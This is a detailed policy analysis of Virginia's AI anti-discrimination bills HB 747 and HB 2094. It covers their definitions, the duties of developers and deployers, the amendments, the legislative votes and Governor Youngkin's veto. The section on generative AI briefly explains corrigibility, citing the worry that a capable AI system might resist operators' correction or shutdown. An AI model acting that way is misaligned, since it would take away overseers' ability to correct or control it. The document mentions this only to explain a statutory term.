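# Virginia's high-risk AI bills, from HB 747 to the veto of HB 2094

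## HB 747, the bill of 2024

Virginia's House Bill 747 and House Bill 2094 would have regulated companies that build or use artificial intelligence to make important decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat, introduced HB 747 in January 2024. A House committee held it over to the following year, and in January 2025 Maldonado introduced HB 2094. That bill passed both chambers, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, 2025, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's bill tracker.

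Both bills were mainly about discrimination. In Pluribus News' *Q&A* on the second bill, Maldonado mentioned hiring software that had removed women or people of color from the candidates a personnel department saw, and housing lotteries that had gone wrong. Existing law lets people challenge discrimination after it happens. Maldonado also wanted companies to check their systems beforehand, and rejected the idea that a state must choose between the two.

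Maldonado is an attorney and consultant who has worked in the technology industry. She is the founding chair of the legislature's Technology & Innovation Caucus and sits on the steering committee of a bipartisan multistate group of lawmakers working on AI policy. Palissery (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also lists her as a member of the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), the legislative commission that later studied the subject. Pluribus News' *AI regulation frameworks emerge in Va., Vt* (2024) reported that James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, shared drafts of an AI bill with Maldonado while she was writing HB 747. Vermont representative Monique Priestley received the same drafts and filed a bill that largely mirrored Virginia's.

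### How a bill moves in Virginia

The Virginia General Assembly has a 100-member House of Delegates and a 40-member Senate. In 2024, Democrats held narrow majorities in both chambers. Regular sessions begin in January and usually last 60 days in even-numbered years and 46 in odd-numbered ones, according to *Your Path to the Virginia General Assembly*, a teaching page.

A new bill goes to a committee, which often sends it to a subcommittee first. According to *How a Bill becomes a Law* (2016), the committee can defeat the bill or report it to the floor as it stands, with amendments, or with a substitute, which is a full replacement text. In an even-numbered year, it can also "continue" the bill, which takes it off that session's agenda but keeps it available under the same number for the next session. The Virginia General Assembly's glossary adds that no bill may carry over from an odd-numbered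 year. The committee could therefore continue HB 747 in 2024, but that option was not available for HB 2094 in 2025.

A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor. The Virginia General Assembly's *How a Bill Becomes a Law in Virginia* lists four options for the governor: sign the bill, send it back with amendments, veto it, or do nothing, in which case the bill becomes law without a signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

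### Definitions and duties in the January text

Most of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), the "Artificial Intelligence Developer Act", depended on the term "consequential decision". The term covered any decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to employment, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or criminal justice. The bill defined a high-risk AI system as one "specifically intended to autonomously make, or be a controlling factor in making," such a decision.

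That definition excluded software that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without displacing human judgment, or performs a "preparatory task" ahead of a decision. The last exclusion is hard to apply because the bill contained no test for telling a preparatory task from a controlling factor. If a program ranks 400 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking has effectively decided the outcome for the other 380 applicants, yet the employer could call it preparation.

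HB 747 defined algorithmic discrimination as discrimination that state or federal law already prohibits and that is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of using a high-risk system for a consequential decision. The bill therefore created no new kind of unlawful discrimination. Maroney's bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), went further by covering any case in which an automated tool materially increased the risk of "unjustified differential treatment or impact" on a protected group.

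HB 747 divided responsibility between developers, the businesses that build or "intentionally and substantially" modify covered systems, and deployers, the businesses that use high-risk systems to make consequential decisions. A developer's duty was chiefly to inform. Before supplying a high-risk system to a deployer, it had to hand over a statement of the system's intended uses, along with documentation on:

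- its known limitations, including foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination;
- its purpose and intended benefits;
- how the developer had evaluated it for validity and explainability;
- what the developer had done to reduce the discrimination risks it knew about;
- how a person could use the system to make a consequential decision, or monitor it while it did so.

The developer also had to give the deployer any information it held that the deployer reasonably needed for an impact assessment, but did not have to disclose trade secrets. For high-risk systems, the Virginia bill imposed a duty of care only on deployers, while Connecticut's bill imposed one on developers as well. Pluribus News therefore overstated Virginia's requirements for these systems when it summarized the Virginia and Vermont bills as requiring developers to ensure that their systems do not discriminate.

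The bill required deployers to use "reasonable care" to avoid foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under this standard, which is the ordinary one in negligence law, a business must take the precautions a sensible business would have taken, and a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. The bill also placed several specific obligations on deployers.

The bill first required a deployer to have a risk management policy and program that named the principles, processes and staff it would use to find, reduce and record discrimination risks. These had to be at least as stringent as the latest version of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or another recognized framework. NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance, but the bill would have made it a legal minimum that changed whenever NIST revised it.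 The program also had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost, but small businesses were not exempt.

The bill also required deployers to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and again within 90 days of any significant update. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and benefits, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, the system's input data and outputs, and how the deployer would monitor it and tell consumers about it. After an update, the deployer also had to report how far actual use had departed from what the developer intended. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment made under another law would count if it was similar enough. Deployers kept these documents themselves and did not have to publish or file them.

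By the time it made a decision about an individual, the deployer had to tell that person that it was using a high-risk system and what the system was for. The bill gave individuals no other rights, so a rejected applicant had no right to an explanation, an appeal or a human review. Deployers also had to publish a general statement of the types of high-risk systems they used and how they managed the risks. All the deployer duties were to start on July 1, 2026, but the developer duties had no such delay.

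Two of the bill's many exemptions look broad. The bill would not have restricted a company's ability to provide a product "specifically requested by a consumer", or to take steps at a consumer's request before entering into a contract. Because a mortgage applicant requests a mortgage, a lender could have argued that either clause covered its AI underwriting, although it would have had to prove that the exemption applied. Connecticut's list of exemptions was much the same but left out these two clauses.

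Only the Attorney General could enforce the act, so individuals could not sue. The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 for a willful one, plus the state's legal costs. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a violation without proving damages, and could demand a company's impact assessments during an investigation. The bill gave businesses no right to cure, which would have let them fix a violation before facing a penalty.

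The penalties were small for a large company, but each violation counted separately, and the bill did not specify how to count violations. If a court counted every unannounced decision as a violation, a lender or employer that handled thousands of applications could have owed a great deal. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *2024 Session Fiscal Impact Statement* (2024) estimated that enforcement would require two attorneys, an investigator and a paralegal, at about $559,708 a year.

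### The section on generative AI

One section covered generative AI, meaning AI that can produce synthetic audio, images, text or video, even if it wasn't used for consequential decisions. The section applied to any system that a developer built or substantially modified on or after October 1, 2024, less than nine months after the bill's introduction. It set no threshold of size or computing power, and it covered systems that a developer "gives" away as well as those it sells.

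Before providing such a system to anyone in Virginia, the developer had to meet three requirements. It had to reduce foreseeable risks, for example by bringing in independent experts, and document those it could not remove. It could use only datasets subject to suitable governance, including checks for bias. Finally, the system had to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety, and cybersecurity" throughout its life cycle. The developer had to assess these levels through testing, documented analysis and evaluations involving independent experts.

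The bill also required the developer to complete an impact assessment, with different contents from the deployer's. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and likely extent of use, any harm the system had already done to health, safety or fundamental rights, the harm it might still do, and how many people that harm might affect. It also had to consider whether those people could opt out, whether they were especially vulnerable, and how easy the results were to reverse.

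Two of the required qualities come from technical research. Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out how a model arrives at its outputs. Corrigibility, a term from AI safety, means that a system lets its operators correct it, change it or shut it down without working against them. The term reflects a worry that a capable system might resist correction that could prevent it from reaching its goal.

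That concept is unusual in a state consumer protection bill, and the wording can be traced to earlier texts. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the European Union's AI Act. Article 28b of that position, printed in the Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), required providers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) to achieve the same six qualities, listed in the same order and assessed by nearly the same methods. Connecticut's bill of February 2024 also contained the list. The wording probably reached Virginia through Connecticut, since Maroney had shared drafts with Maldonado, though Maldonado could also have taken it directly from the European text.

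The Parliament's version of the passage called for reducing risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Connecticut's named other risks, including unlawful disparate impact and injuries for which state law already gives a remedy. HB 747 referred to the foreseeable risks "described in this section", but the section didn't list any. The closest equivalent was the mention of health, safety and fundamental rights in the impact assessment. HB 747 also changed the scope of the six qualities, which the European and Connecticut provisions applied to general-purpose models. Virginia's bill applied them to every generative system, including simple image generators, for which it is hard to say what corrigibility would mean.

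HB 747 did not define corrigibility or interpretability, or say what level of either was "appropriate". It also did not say who counted as an independent expert or how much modification was "substantial", though Connecticut's bill did define substantial modification. In practice, the first official interpretation would have come from the Attorney General in an enforcement action, after the developer had released its system. The bill also required developers to equip search engines and social media platforms to perform their duties under the act, but it gave those services no duties, which suggests hasty drafting.

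### The substitute and the vote to continue

HB 747 was still being revised when it reached the legislature, and JCOTS placed it in its category "recommended in concept", for bills that came before the commission as drafts "still actively being modified". BSA, a trade group for business software companies, had urged laws that distinguish developers from deployers and require impact assessments for high-risk systems. Its director of state advocacy, Matt Lenz, told Pluribus News that the Virginia and Vermont bills were a positive step but needed improvement "to ensure they work in practice".

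On February 5, 2024, the House Committee on Communications, Technology and Innovation took up a replacement text, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747 Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024). The enforcement section stayed almost the same, as did the NIST minimum and the July 2026 date for deployers. The main differences were these:

| Subject | January text | February 5 substitute |
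|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Separate section of developer duties | No duties; some definitions remain |
| Deployer's basic duty | Use reasonable care to avoid foreseeable discrimination risks | Avoid any foreseeable discrimination risk |
| Technical standards | No presumption of compliance | Systems that meet "artificial intelligence standards" presumed to comply with related requirements |
| "Consumer" | No definition | Virginia resident acting for self or household, not in a commercial or employment context |
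| What developers may withhold | Trade secrets | Trade secrets and any confidential or proprietary information |

Removing the generative AI section brought the bill back to a single subject, reflected in its new title, "High-risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act". The corrigibility requirement was removed along with that section. The bill still defined generative AI and synthetic content, though none of its remaining duties used those definitions.

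The other changes mostly eased the burden on developers. The wider secrecy clause could have exempted much of the information they had to disclose, since a company may regard almost any internal test result as proprietary. The presumption of compliance was sensibly meant to let a company know it was legally safe if it followed a technical standard. But the substitute did not specify a standard or a body to choose one, and it referred to "associated regulations" without giving any agency the power to write them.

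The definition of "consumer" caused two problems. First, consequential decisions still included those affecting a consumer's access to employment, but a person acting in an employment context was no longer a consumer. One could read this as covering job applicants but not existing employees, or as giving the word "employment" no effect. The law firm Ogletree Deakins later pointed to the same pair of clauses in HB 2094. Second, the substitute defined a developer as a business whose high-risk system reaches "consumers in the Commonwealth". Taken literally, this would have excluded a company that sold tenant-screening software only to landlords, though the disclosure duties were meant for such companies.

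The rule for deployers became stricter because it no longer referred to "reasonable care". A business that had taken every sensible precaution would still have broken the law if a foreseeable risk remained. The same section required the business to record any foreseeable risk in its impact assessment, along with the steps it had taken against that risk "to the extent feasible", which implies that some risk would remain. An honest assessment could therefore have become evidence of a violation, and the Attorney General could demand to see it. The presumption about standards might have offered some protection if it had been clear which standards counted. It is unclear whether the drafters meant to make the rule this strict.

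The committee voted by voice that same day to continue the bill to 2025 with the substitute rather than send it to the floor, according to LegiScan's *VA HB747*. A voice vote leaves no tally of members' votes, and neither LegiScan's history nor the one in Open States' *HB 747* gives a reason for the delay.

Continuing HB 747 kept it alive only formally. Fairfax County Public Schools' *2024 General Assembly Session* (2024) explains that committees rarely take up a continued bill again and that sponsors typically file a new one instead. The last entry in BillTrack50's *VA HB747*, dated November 18, 2024, shows that the bill was still in the committee that had postponed it.

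## The 2024 study and what HB 2094 required

After the House committee postponed HB 747, JCOTS spent the second half of 2024 on two AI assignments. Senator Lashrecse Aird's Senate Bill 487 required the commission to report by December 1 on how public bodies in Virginia use AI. HB 747, which concerned private companies, went to the commission's AI subcommittee for review. Many of the same people worked on both. Senator Adam Ebbin chaired the subcommittee, and two of its other three members, Aird and Maldonado, were reviewing their own bills.

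### The review of HB 747

The *Meeting Summary* (2024) for July 17 from the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) lists HB 747 among six bills proposed for study. Two doctoral students on policy fellowships, Yasasi Abeysinghe and Gates Palissery, introduced the subcommittee to AI tools, definitions and state policy. Members then discussed adopting the European Union's definition of AI. According to JCOTS's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024), the full commission had heard earlier that day from Ryan Harkins, a policy director at Microsoft, and from two lawyers at the firm Woods Rogers, who described the EU's AI Act and Colorado's new AI law.

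On September 3, Palissery compared HB 747 with laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Maryland. She warned that a system can discriminate by race indirectly if it relies on a stand-in such as a zip code. Maldonado described her bill as "industry agnostic" and said she wanted to adjust its definitions, according to JCOTS's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for that date. Ebbin told staff to draft language merging HB 747 with Aird's bill. The two bills still came up for separate votes in December, and the annual report gives no reason.

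On September 16, several stakeholders, whom the annual report does not name, objected that they could not reliably tell when a software package contained AI, and that keeping an inventory of all their software would be a burden. This was a practical problem for deployers, such as employers, because they can't assess systems they don't know they have. The Virginia Association of Counties (VACo) also testified that day about compliance costs and local autonomy, but its concerns were mostly about AI in government.

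Maldonado outlined her revisions on October 7. The new bill would clarify the duty of care and add a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a company took reasonable care unless the Attorney General proves otherwise. It would also give developers a chance to fix violations, require external audits and avoid unduly burdening small businesses. The final text of HB 2094 kept the presumption and the chance to fix violations, but it did not require audits and had no exemption for small businesses.

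On December 3 the subcommittee and the full commission both endorsed HB 747 "in concept". JCOTS's list of endorsed bills places it under that heading and SB 487 under "recommended". The commission had therefore endorsed the idea of the bill, not the wording that Maldonado filed as HB 2094 five weeks later.

### The report on public bodies and its companion bills

Palissery also wrote the report that SB 487 required, *Artificial Intelligence: Policy and Practice*, published in November 2024. She had spent the summer as a fellow in Aird's office. The report found no comprehensive federal AI law and a patchwork of state laws. It found that Virginia had rules for executive agencies but none for business. VITA, the state's IT agency, already required agencies to register AI systems and get approval for them, and barred "blackbox" AI from making decisions.

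Palissery cited research that found AI bias against disabled people in hiring, and a skin cancer detector that had learned to treat rulers in photographs as a sign of cancer. But she also cited a validation study, based on California data, which indicated that Virginia's pretrial risk assessment tool did not produce racially discriminatory outcomes.

The report made four recommendations, each worded as something the legislature "may wish to consider":

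- put VITA's AI policy into law;
- create an advisory committee on AI;
- regulate AI use by both private and public entities, according to risk;
- require companies to get people's consent before using their data, instead of letting people opt out.

Only the third was directly relevant to HB 747. Palissery suggested the NIST framework as a guide and noted that a risk-based law could leave spell-checkers and spam filters unregulated. This gave Maldonado's approach some support, but the analysis requested in SB 487 was of government use, so the report was not a study of what regulation would cost Virginia companies or how often their systems discriminate.

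Two companion bills in 2025 would have regulated government use of high-risk AI. Delegate Bonita Anthony's HB 2046 passed the House 51–47 and cleared two Senate committees with no dissenting votes, but failed on February 22 without a floor vote in the Senate, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *High-risk artificial intelligence; development, deployment, and use by public bodies, report* (2025). Aird's SB 1214 passed the Senate with 40 votes in favor, then died in the House Appropriations Committee, according to FastDemocracy's page of the same title (2025).

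### Which systems HB 2094 covered

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) is the enrolled text of HB 2094, the version both chambers passed and sent to the governor. It defined a high-risk AI system as one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a "substantial factor" in making one. It defined "substantial factor" in two steps, whereas HB 747 had used the phrase "controlling factor" without defining it.

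An AI output was a substantial factor only if it could alter the outcome and was the "principal basis" for the decision. Principal basis meant using the output without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or without "meaningful consideration by a human", so a substantial factor had to be close to the whole decision, despite its name.

The definition left unclear whether a system is high-risk if a manager approves whatever it recommends without thinking, an important case. The definition covered decisions made without human involvement or meaningful consideration. If both must be missing, the manager's click counts as human involvement and the system is not high-risk. If only one must be missing, the system is high-risk because nobody gave the output meaningful consideration. The second reading seems better because there can be no meaningful consideration without human involvement,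 so the first reading would make the second phrase pointless. The bill also required courts to read its consumer protections broadly. Still, a company could have argued for the first reading.

HB 2094 kept HB 747's exclusions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks and added a list of 19 excluded technologies. Most, such as calculators and spreadsheets, were uncontroversial. The last was broader and covered technology that talks with consumers in natural language to give information or make recommendations, if an acceptable use policy prohibited discriminatory or unlawful content. The bill did not require the company to enforce that policy.

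Further exemptions removed much of what the definition of consequential decisions covered. The definition included insurance and lending, but the bill exempted insurers already regulated for unfair discrimination and treated banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders as compliant if a regulator's published guidance on high-risk AI applied to them. The bill also exempted many health care uses and, read literally, any company that "facilitates or engages in" telehealth. A hospital offering video appointments could therefore have been exempt from the rules on its hiring software.

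The definition also listed parole and probation, but governments could not be deployers. A vendor that sold parole software only to the state would not have been a developer either, because its system would not have reached any deployer or consumer. Since both companion bills had failed, that part of the definition would have had almost no effect.

### What developers and deployers had to do

HB 2094 required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but only those arising from "intended and contracted uses". It also required them to give deployers much the same documentation as under HB 747, a description of how not to use the system, and enough information to complete an impact assessment. Developers had 90 days after a substantial modification to update their disclosures.

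Deployers also owed reasonable care, which replaced the near-impossible standard in HB 747's substitute. They needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A system that conformed to one of these frameworks was presumed to comply with the related requirements. This partly fixed a gap in HB 747's substitute, which had offered a similar presumption without naming any standard.

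HB 747 allowed deployers 90 days after a significant update to complete a new impact assessment, while HB 2094 required one before they used the updated system for a consequential decision. The enrolled text of HB 2094 did not define "significant update", although an earlier draft had. HB 2094 also required deployers to keep each assessment and the raw data behind their performance tests for at least three years after they stopped using the system.

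HB 2094 gave individuals more than HB 747 had. By the time a deployer used a high-risk system "to interact with a consumer", it had to explain in plain language what the system was for, which personal characteristics it measured and how, and what part humans played. If the decision went against the consumer and relied on personal data beyond what the consumer had supplied directly, the deployer also had to:

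- state the main reasons, including how the AI had contributed and where the data came from;
- let the consumer correct inaccurate data;
- offer an appeal, with human review if "technically reasonable and practicable".

The condition about outside data limited these rights considerably. A lender would have owed an explanation if it rejected someone after checking a purchased database, but not if it relied entirely on the applicant's own form.

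HB 2094 also required developers to make synthetic content identifiable when the system produced it, using industry-standard tools or their own. This rule applied only to high-risk generative systems, although Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* summarized it as covering generative AI outputs with limited exceptions. Text-only content and content unlikely to mislead a reasonable person were exempt. Few systems both make decisions such as who gets a loan and generate images or audio, so the rule would have had little effect.

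Companies could withhold trade secrets, information whose disclosure would create a security risk, and confidential information protected by state or federal law. Unlike HB 747's substitute, HB 2094 did not protect everything a company might call proprietary. A company that withheld information had to say so and explain why.

### Penalties and the right to cure

HB 2094 kept HB 747's penalties and again let only the Attorney General sue. Before suing, the Attorney General had to consult the company about whether it could fix the violation. If it could, the Attorney General had discretion to give it 45 days to do so, after considering factors such as the company's size, the number of violations and the likelihood of public injury. No other part of the bill took a company's size into account.

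A company that found a violation itself had stronger protection. It could defend itself in court by showing that it had fixed the violation within 45 days, notified the Attorney General with evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with the act. All the duties were to begin on July 1, 2026, whereas HB 747 had delayed only deployers' duties.

### How the bill changed between January and February

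The bill Maldonado introduced on January 7 also covered integrators and distributors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on the development, deployment and use of high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025). An integrator is a company that builds someone else's AI system into its own software product. On January 27 a House committee proposed a substitute that still had a section on integrators. It differed from the enrolled text in several other ways:

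| Subject | House committee substitute, January 27 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Integrators | Separate duties from September 2026 | No separate duties |
| Presumption that a deployer took care | Required compliance and outside audits for bias and governance | Required compliance only |
| Telling consumers the decision | Within three business days | "Without undue delay" |
| Reasons, correction and appeal | For every adverse decision | Only when the decision relied on outside personal data |
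| Public web page | System's logic, data sources and latest impact assessment results | No such page |
| Marking of synthetic content | Developers of any generative system | Developers of high-risk generative systems |
| Who counts as a developer | Maker of a system provided to consumers | Maker of a system provided to deployers or consumers |

Most of these changes reduced companies' obligations. But the audit provision was badly designed because a deployer's legal protection depended on the developer hiring an auditor from the Attorney General's list. An employer could have met every requirement and still lost the presumption because its vendor had not paid for an audit.

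The definition of a developer in HB 2094's January substitute had the same flaw as the one in HB 747's substitute. It could have excluded a vendor that sold only to landlords or employers. The enrolled text fixed the definition, which made the bill broader.

According to the Virginia Public Access Project's history of HB 2094, the full House adopted a later Appropriations Committee substitute with amendments from Maldonado, not the January 27 version. By February 12, a draft before a Senate committee omitted integrators and the audit condition and was close to the final wording, so the main cuts came within about two weeks.

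### Where Virginia's bill was narrower than Colorado's law

Like Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in May 2024, HB 2094 distinguished developers from deployers and focused on algorithmic discrimination. *Victory in Virginia* quotes Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, who called Virginia's version "notably narrower in scope". Much of the difference comes from the bills' definitions.

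Colorado's law applied to any "machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs, while HB 2094 applied only to systems based on machine learning. A program that awards applicants fixed points under rules written by a person would fall outside Virginia's definition. In Colorado, an output could be a substantial factor if it assisted in making a decision and could alter the outcome. Virginia's principal basis test was much stricter. Colorado also covered decisions about the cost or terms of a service, such as a higher interest rate, while HB 2094 covered only decisions to provide or deny the service. Colorado counted any state resident as a consumer, while HB 2094 excluded people acting in a commercial or employment context.

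Rice also noted that Virginia, unlike Colorado, did not require companies to report to the Attorney General or make public disclosures. Rice is right about reporting, although the Attorney General could demand documents during an investigation. The claim about public disclosures needs a small qualification, because HB 2094 required deployers to make a summary of their risk management "readily available", without specifying to whom.

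HB 2094 was narrower than Colorado's law in some respects but broader in its treatment of small deployers. Colorado excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties if they met certain conditions, and Virginia's bill had no equivalent.

### A hiring example under all three texts

Suppose a vendor sells an employer software that scores job applications, and a manager makes the final choice.

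Under HB 747 as introduced, the system was high-risk if the score was a controlling factor and not just preparation for the manager's decision, but the bill did not make that distinction clear. The bill also did not define "consumer," but it listed access to employment, so an applicant almost certainly counted. If the system was high-risk, the vendor had to give the employer documentation, and the employer had to meet all the deployer duties, including completing an impact assessment and notifying applicants.

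HB 747's substitute also left unclear whether the system was high-risk. Its new definitions cast doubt on whether the applicant was a consumer and whether a vendor that sold only to employers was a developer. If the act did apply, the employer had to avoid every foreseeable risk of discrimination.

Under HB 2094, the answer depended on what the manager did with the scores:

| Manager's practice | Is the system high-risk? |
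|---|---|
| Reads every application and weighs the score against other evidence | Probably not |
| Approves the software's choices without considering them | Probably, but the wording is disputable |
| Reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications out of 400 | Probably, unless the ranking is a "preparatory task" |

In the last case, no human reviewed the other 380 applications, so the score was the principal basis for rejecting them.

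The definition also depended on what the system was "specifically intended" to do, but the bill did not specify whose intention mattered. A vendor might sell its product as an aid to human judgment, while an employer uses it to reject applicants automatically. The vendor could then argue that the system was not high-risk, and the employer might try the same argument.

HB 2094 kept the clauses that had made it unclear whether a job applicant counted as a consumer. Ogletree Deakins concluded that applicants appeared to be covered, which is the more sensible reading. A current employee seeking a promotion would have had a much weaker claim to coverage.

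If the system was high-risk and the applicant was a consumer, the vendor had to use reasonable care and give the employer the required documentation. The employer needed a risk management program and an impact assessment before using the software. It was less clear whether the employer had to notify applicants, because that duty applied when a system was used to "interact" with a consumer, and software that scores résumés in the background may never do that.

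The employer would also have had to send the applicant its decision without undue delay. If the software had used outside data, such as a social media profile, a rejected applicant could have asked for reasons, corrected errors and appealed, but she would have had none of these rights if it had relied only on her own résumé.

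## The vote, the veto and the arguments

HB 2094 passed almost entirely on Democratic votes. Schmidt (2025), in *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown*, put the party's majorities at 51–49 in the House and 21–19 in the Senate. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists these votes on the bill:

| Date in 2025 | Who voted | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House technology committee | 12 | 10 |
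| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | 12 | 10 |
| February 4 | Full House | 51 | 47 |
| February 12 | Senate technology committee | 9 | 3, with 3 abstaining |
| February 14 | Senate finance committee | 9 | 4 |
| February 19 | Full Senate | 21 | 19 |
| February 20 | Full House, accepting the Senate's text | 52 | 46 |

In the Senate, every Democrat voted yes and every Republican voted no. All 51 House Democrats voted for the bill on both February 4 and February 20. The extra vote on February 20 came from Baxter Ennis, a Republican who had voted no the first time. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wrote in *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) that the bill had passed with bipartisan support, but Ennis was the only Republican to vote for it on the floor of either chamber.

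Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate technology committee that they supported the amended bill. Maldonado told the same committee that she had worked with "tens and tens of stakeholders" for over a year, and that each had won some points and lost others.

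### The veto and the vote to override

The legislature sent Youngkin the bill on March 11, and he had until the end of March 24 to act on it. The Constitution of Virginia's section *Presentation of bills; powers of Governor; vetoes and amendments* allowed him to sign it, veto it or return it with amendments.

Youngkin could realistically have returned the bill with amendments, such as an exemption for small businesses. Lawmakers needed only a simple majority to act on a governor's amendments, Newsday (2025) reported. Maldonado had said in February that she was open to further changes. Youngkin amended 159 other bills that session, according to the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Completes Action on Legislation* (2025). But on March 24 he vetoed HB 2094, one of 157 vetoes, and his statement did not explain why amendments would not have been enough.

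Overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 67 delegates and 27 senators if every member voted. The bill's final tallies were 15 votes short of that in the House and six short in the Senate.

On April 2, House Democrats tried to override 13 of Youngkin's vetoes and failed each time. The Senate took up none of the vetoed bills. Schmidt called the effort "ultimately symbolic" and linked it to that year's elections, when every House seat was on the ballot. Schmidt described the override attempts on six bills, but HB 2094 was not one of them. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) lists "House sustained Governor's veto" for April 2 but gives no vote count, so it is unclear whether delegates voted on this bill separately.

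### Did existing law already cover the problem?

In *Governor's Veto* (2025), Governor Youngkin wrote that many laws already protected consumers and set companies' responsibilities on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. He was right that the discrimination HB 2094 targeted was already illegal, since the bill covered only "unlawful" differential treatment. Ogletree Deakins warned companies that they could still be liable if an AI tool produced biased hiring decisions.

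But discrimination law mostly applies after harm has occurred. It does not generally require an employer to assess its software for bias before using it, or to tell applicants that software is scoring them. Ogletree Deakins noted that, after the veto, Virginia law would not explicitly require the impact assessments, disclosures or risk management programs in HB 2094. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act does require companies that handle a lot of personal data to assess some kinds of profiling, but it exempts data about job applicants.

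This gap makes the existing remedies harder to use. An applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her 300th out of 400 has little reason to suspect discrimination and no obvious way to prove it. Maldonado proposed adding checks beforehand.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, made a more careful version of Youngkin's argument. In a letter on February 19, the day the Senate passed the bill, it urged a veto and said lawmakers should add rules only where existing laws fell short. It complained that the General Assembly had not analyzed whether Virginia law already covered these harms, or how the bill would affect smaller businesses. It also said the bill failed to "harmonize" with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's main anti-discrimination law.

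The complaint about smaller businesses has some merit, since the state's 2024 report covered AI in government and included no estimate of companies' costs. The claim about the Human Rights Act is weaker. HB 2094 relied on existing law to define what was unlawful, preserved people's existing rights to sue, and imposed no obligation that would adversely affect rights under that act.

The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry coalition separate from the U.S. Chamber, also preferred existing law. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that Virginia should strengthen its civil rights laws, and a few lines later that it should "just enforce the laws already on the books". These are different proposals, and the first implies that current law may not be enough. His colleague Brianna January argued that it is often hard to tell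 whether discrimination came from a system's training data or from the person who approved its decision. That seems like a reason to keep the kind of records HB 2094 required, because an investigator could use them to identify the source.

### What Executive Order 30 covered

Youngkin also pointed to Executive Order 30, which he had signed on January 18, 2024, as evidence that he supported responsible governance of AI. *EO 30* directed VITA to publish AI standards that executive branch agencies had to follow. These included an approval process, disclaimers on anything AI produced, and protections for private citizens' data. The order also called for standards for state law enforcement and guidance for schools, and set up a task force to advise the administration.

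The order applied to private companies only if they supplied AI to the state. A vendor that sold software to a Virginia agency had to meet VITA's standards, but a private landlord or employer that used the same software for its own decisions did not. In *Breaking Down Virginia Gov. Youngkin's New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, ALEC, a conservative group of state legislators, praised the order for focusing on government and protecting "private sector innovation".

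HB 2094 excluded governments from its duties, so it had very little overlap with the order, which covered the executive branch. The order therefore could not substitute for the bill. Youngkin described the order accurately and did not claim that it reached beyond the executive branch.

### Was the framework too rigid?

Youngkin wrote that the bill's "rigid framework" did not account for how quickly AI was changing. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's risk management provisions, which relied on outside frameworks, such as NIST's and ISO's, that could change without new legislation. The Attorney General could also designate other frameworks. Adam Cappio, an analyst at the Transparency Coalition, argued that naming the standards made clear to companies what compliance required.

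*After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this reliance on standards "business-friendly". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had earlier accused Virginia of building on Europe's "failed regulatory model". CSIS compared the bill with the European Union's AI Act and found that Virginia had borrowed some of its concepts, including the four exclusions for minor tasks, but that the differences were much larger. The European law sets technical requirements for AI products, such as accuracy and cybersecurity, while HB 2094 mainly told companies what to assess, document and disclose.

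Youngkin's criticism fits the impact assessments better. The bill required a new assessment for each "significant update" but did not define that term, so a company whose vendor released a new model every few months might have had to repeat the assessment each time. The bill made an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the initial assessment had covered the expected changes. But the exception was in the definition of a different term, "intentional and substantial modification", so it did not clearly remove the need for a new assessment. The bill also gave no agency the power to settle such questions by regulation.

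### The burden on small firms

Youngkin's strongest objection was that the bill put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" without large legal departments. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, confirmed that the bill had no revenue threshold or other exemption for small businesses. The U.S. Chamber made the same point and contrasted the bill with Virginia's privacy law, which exempts many smaller companies.

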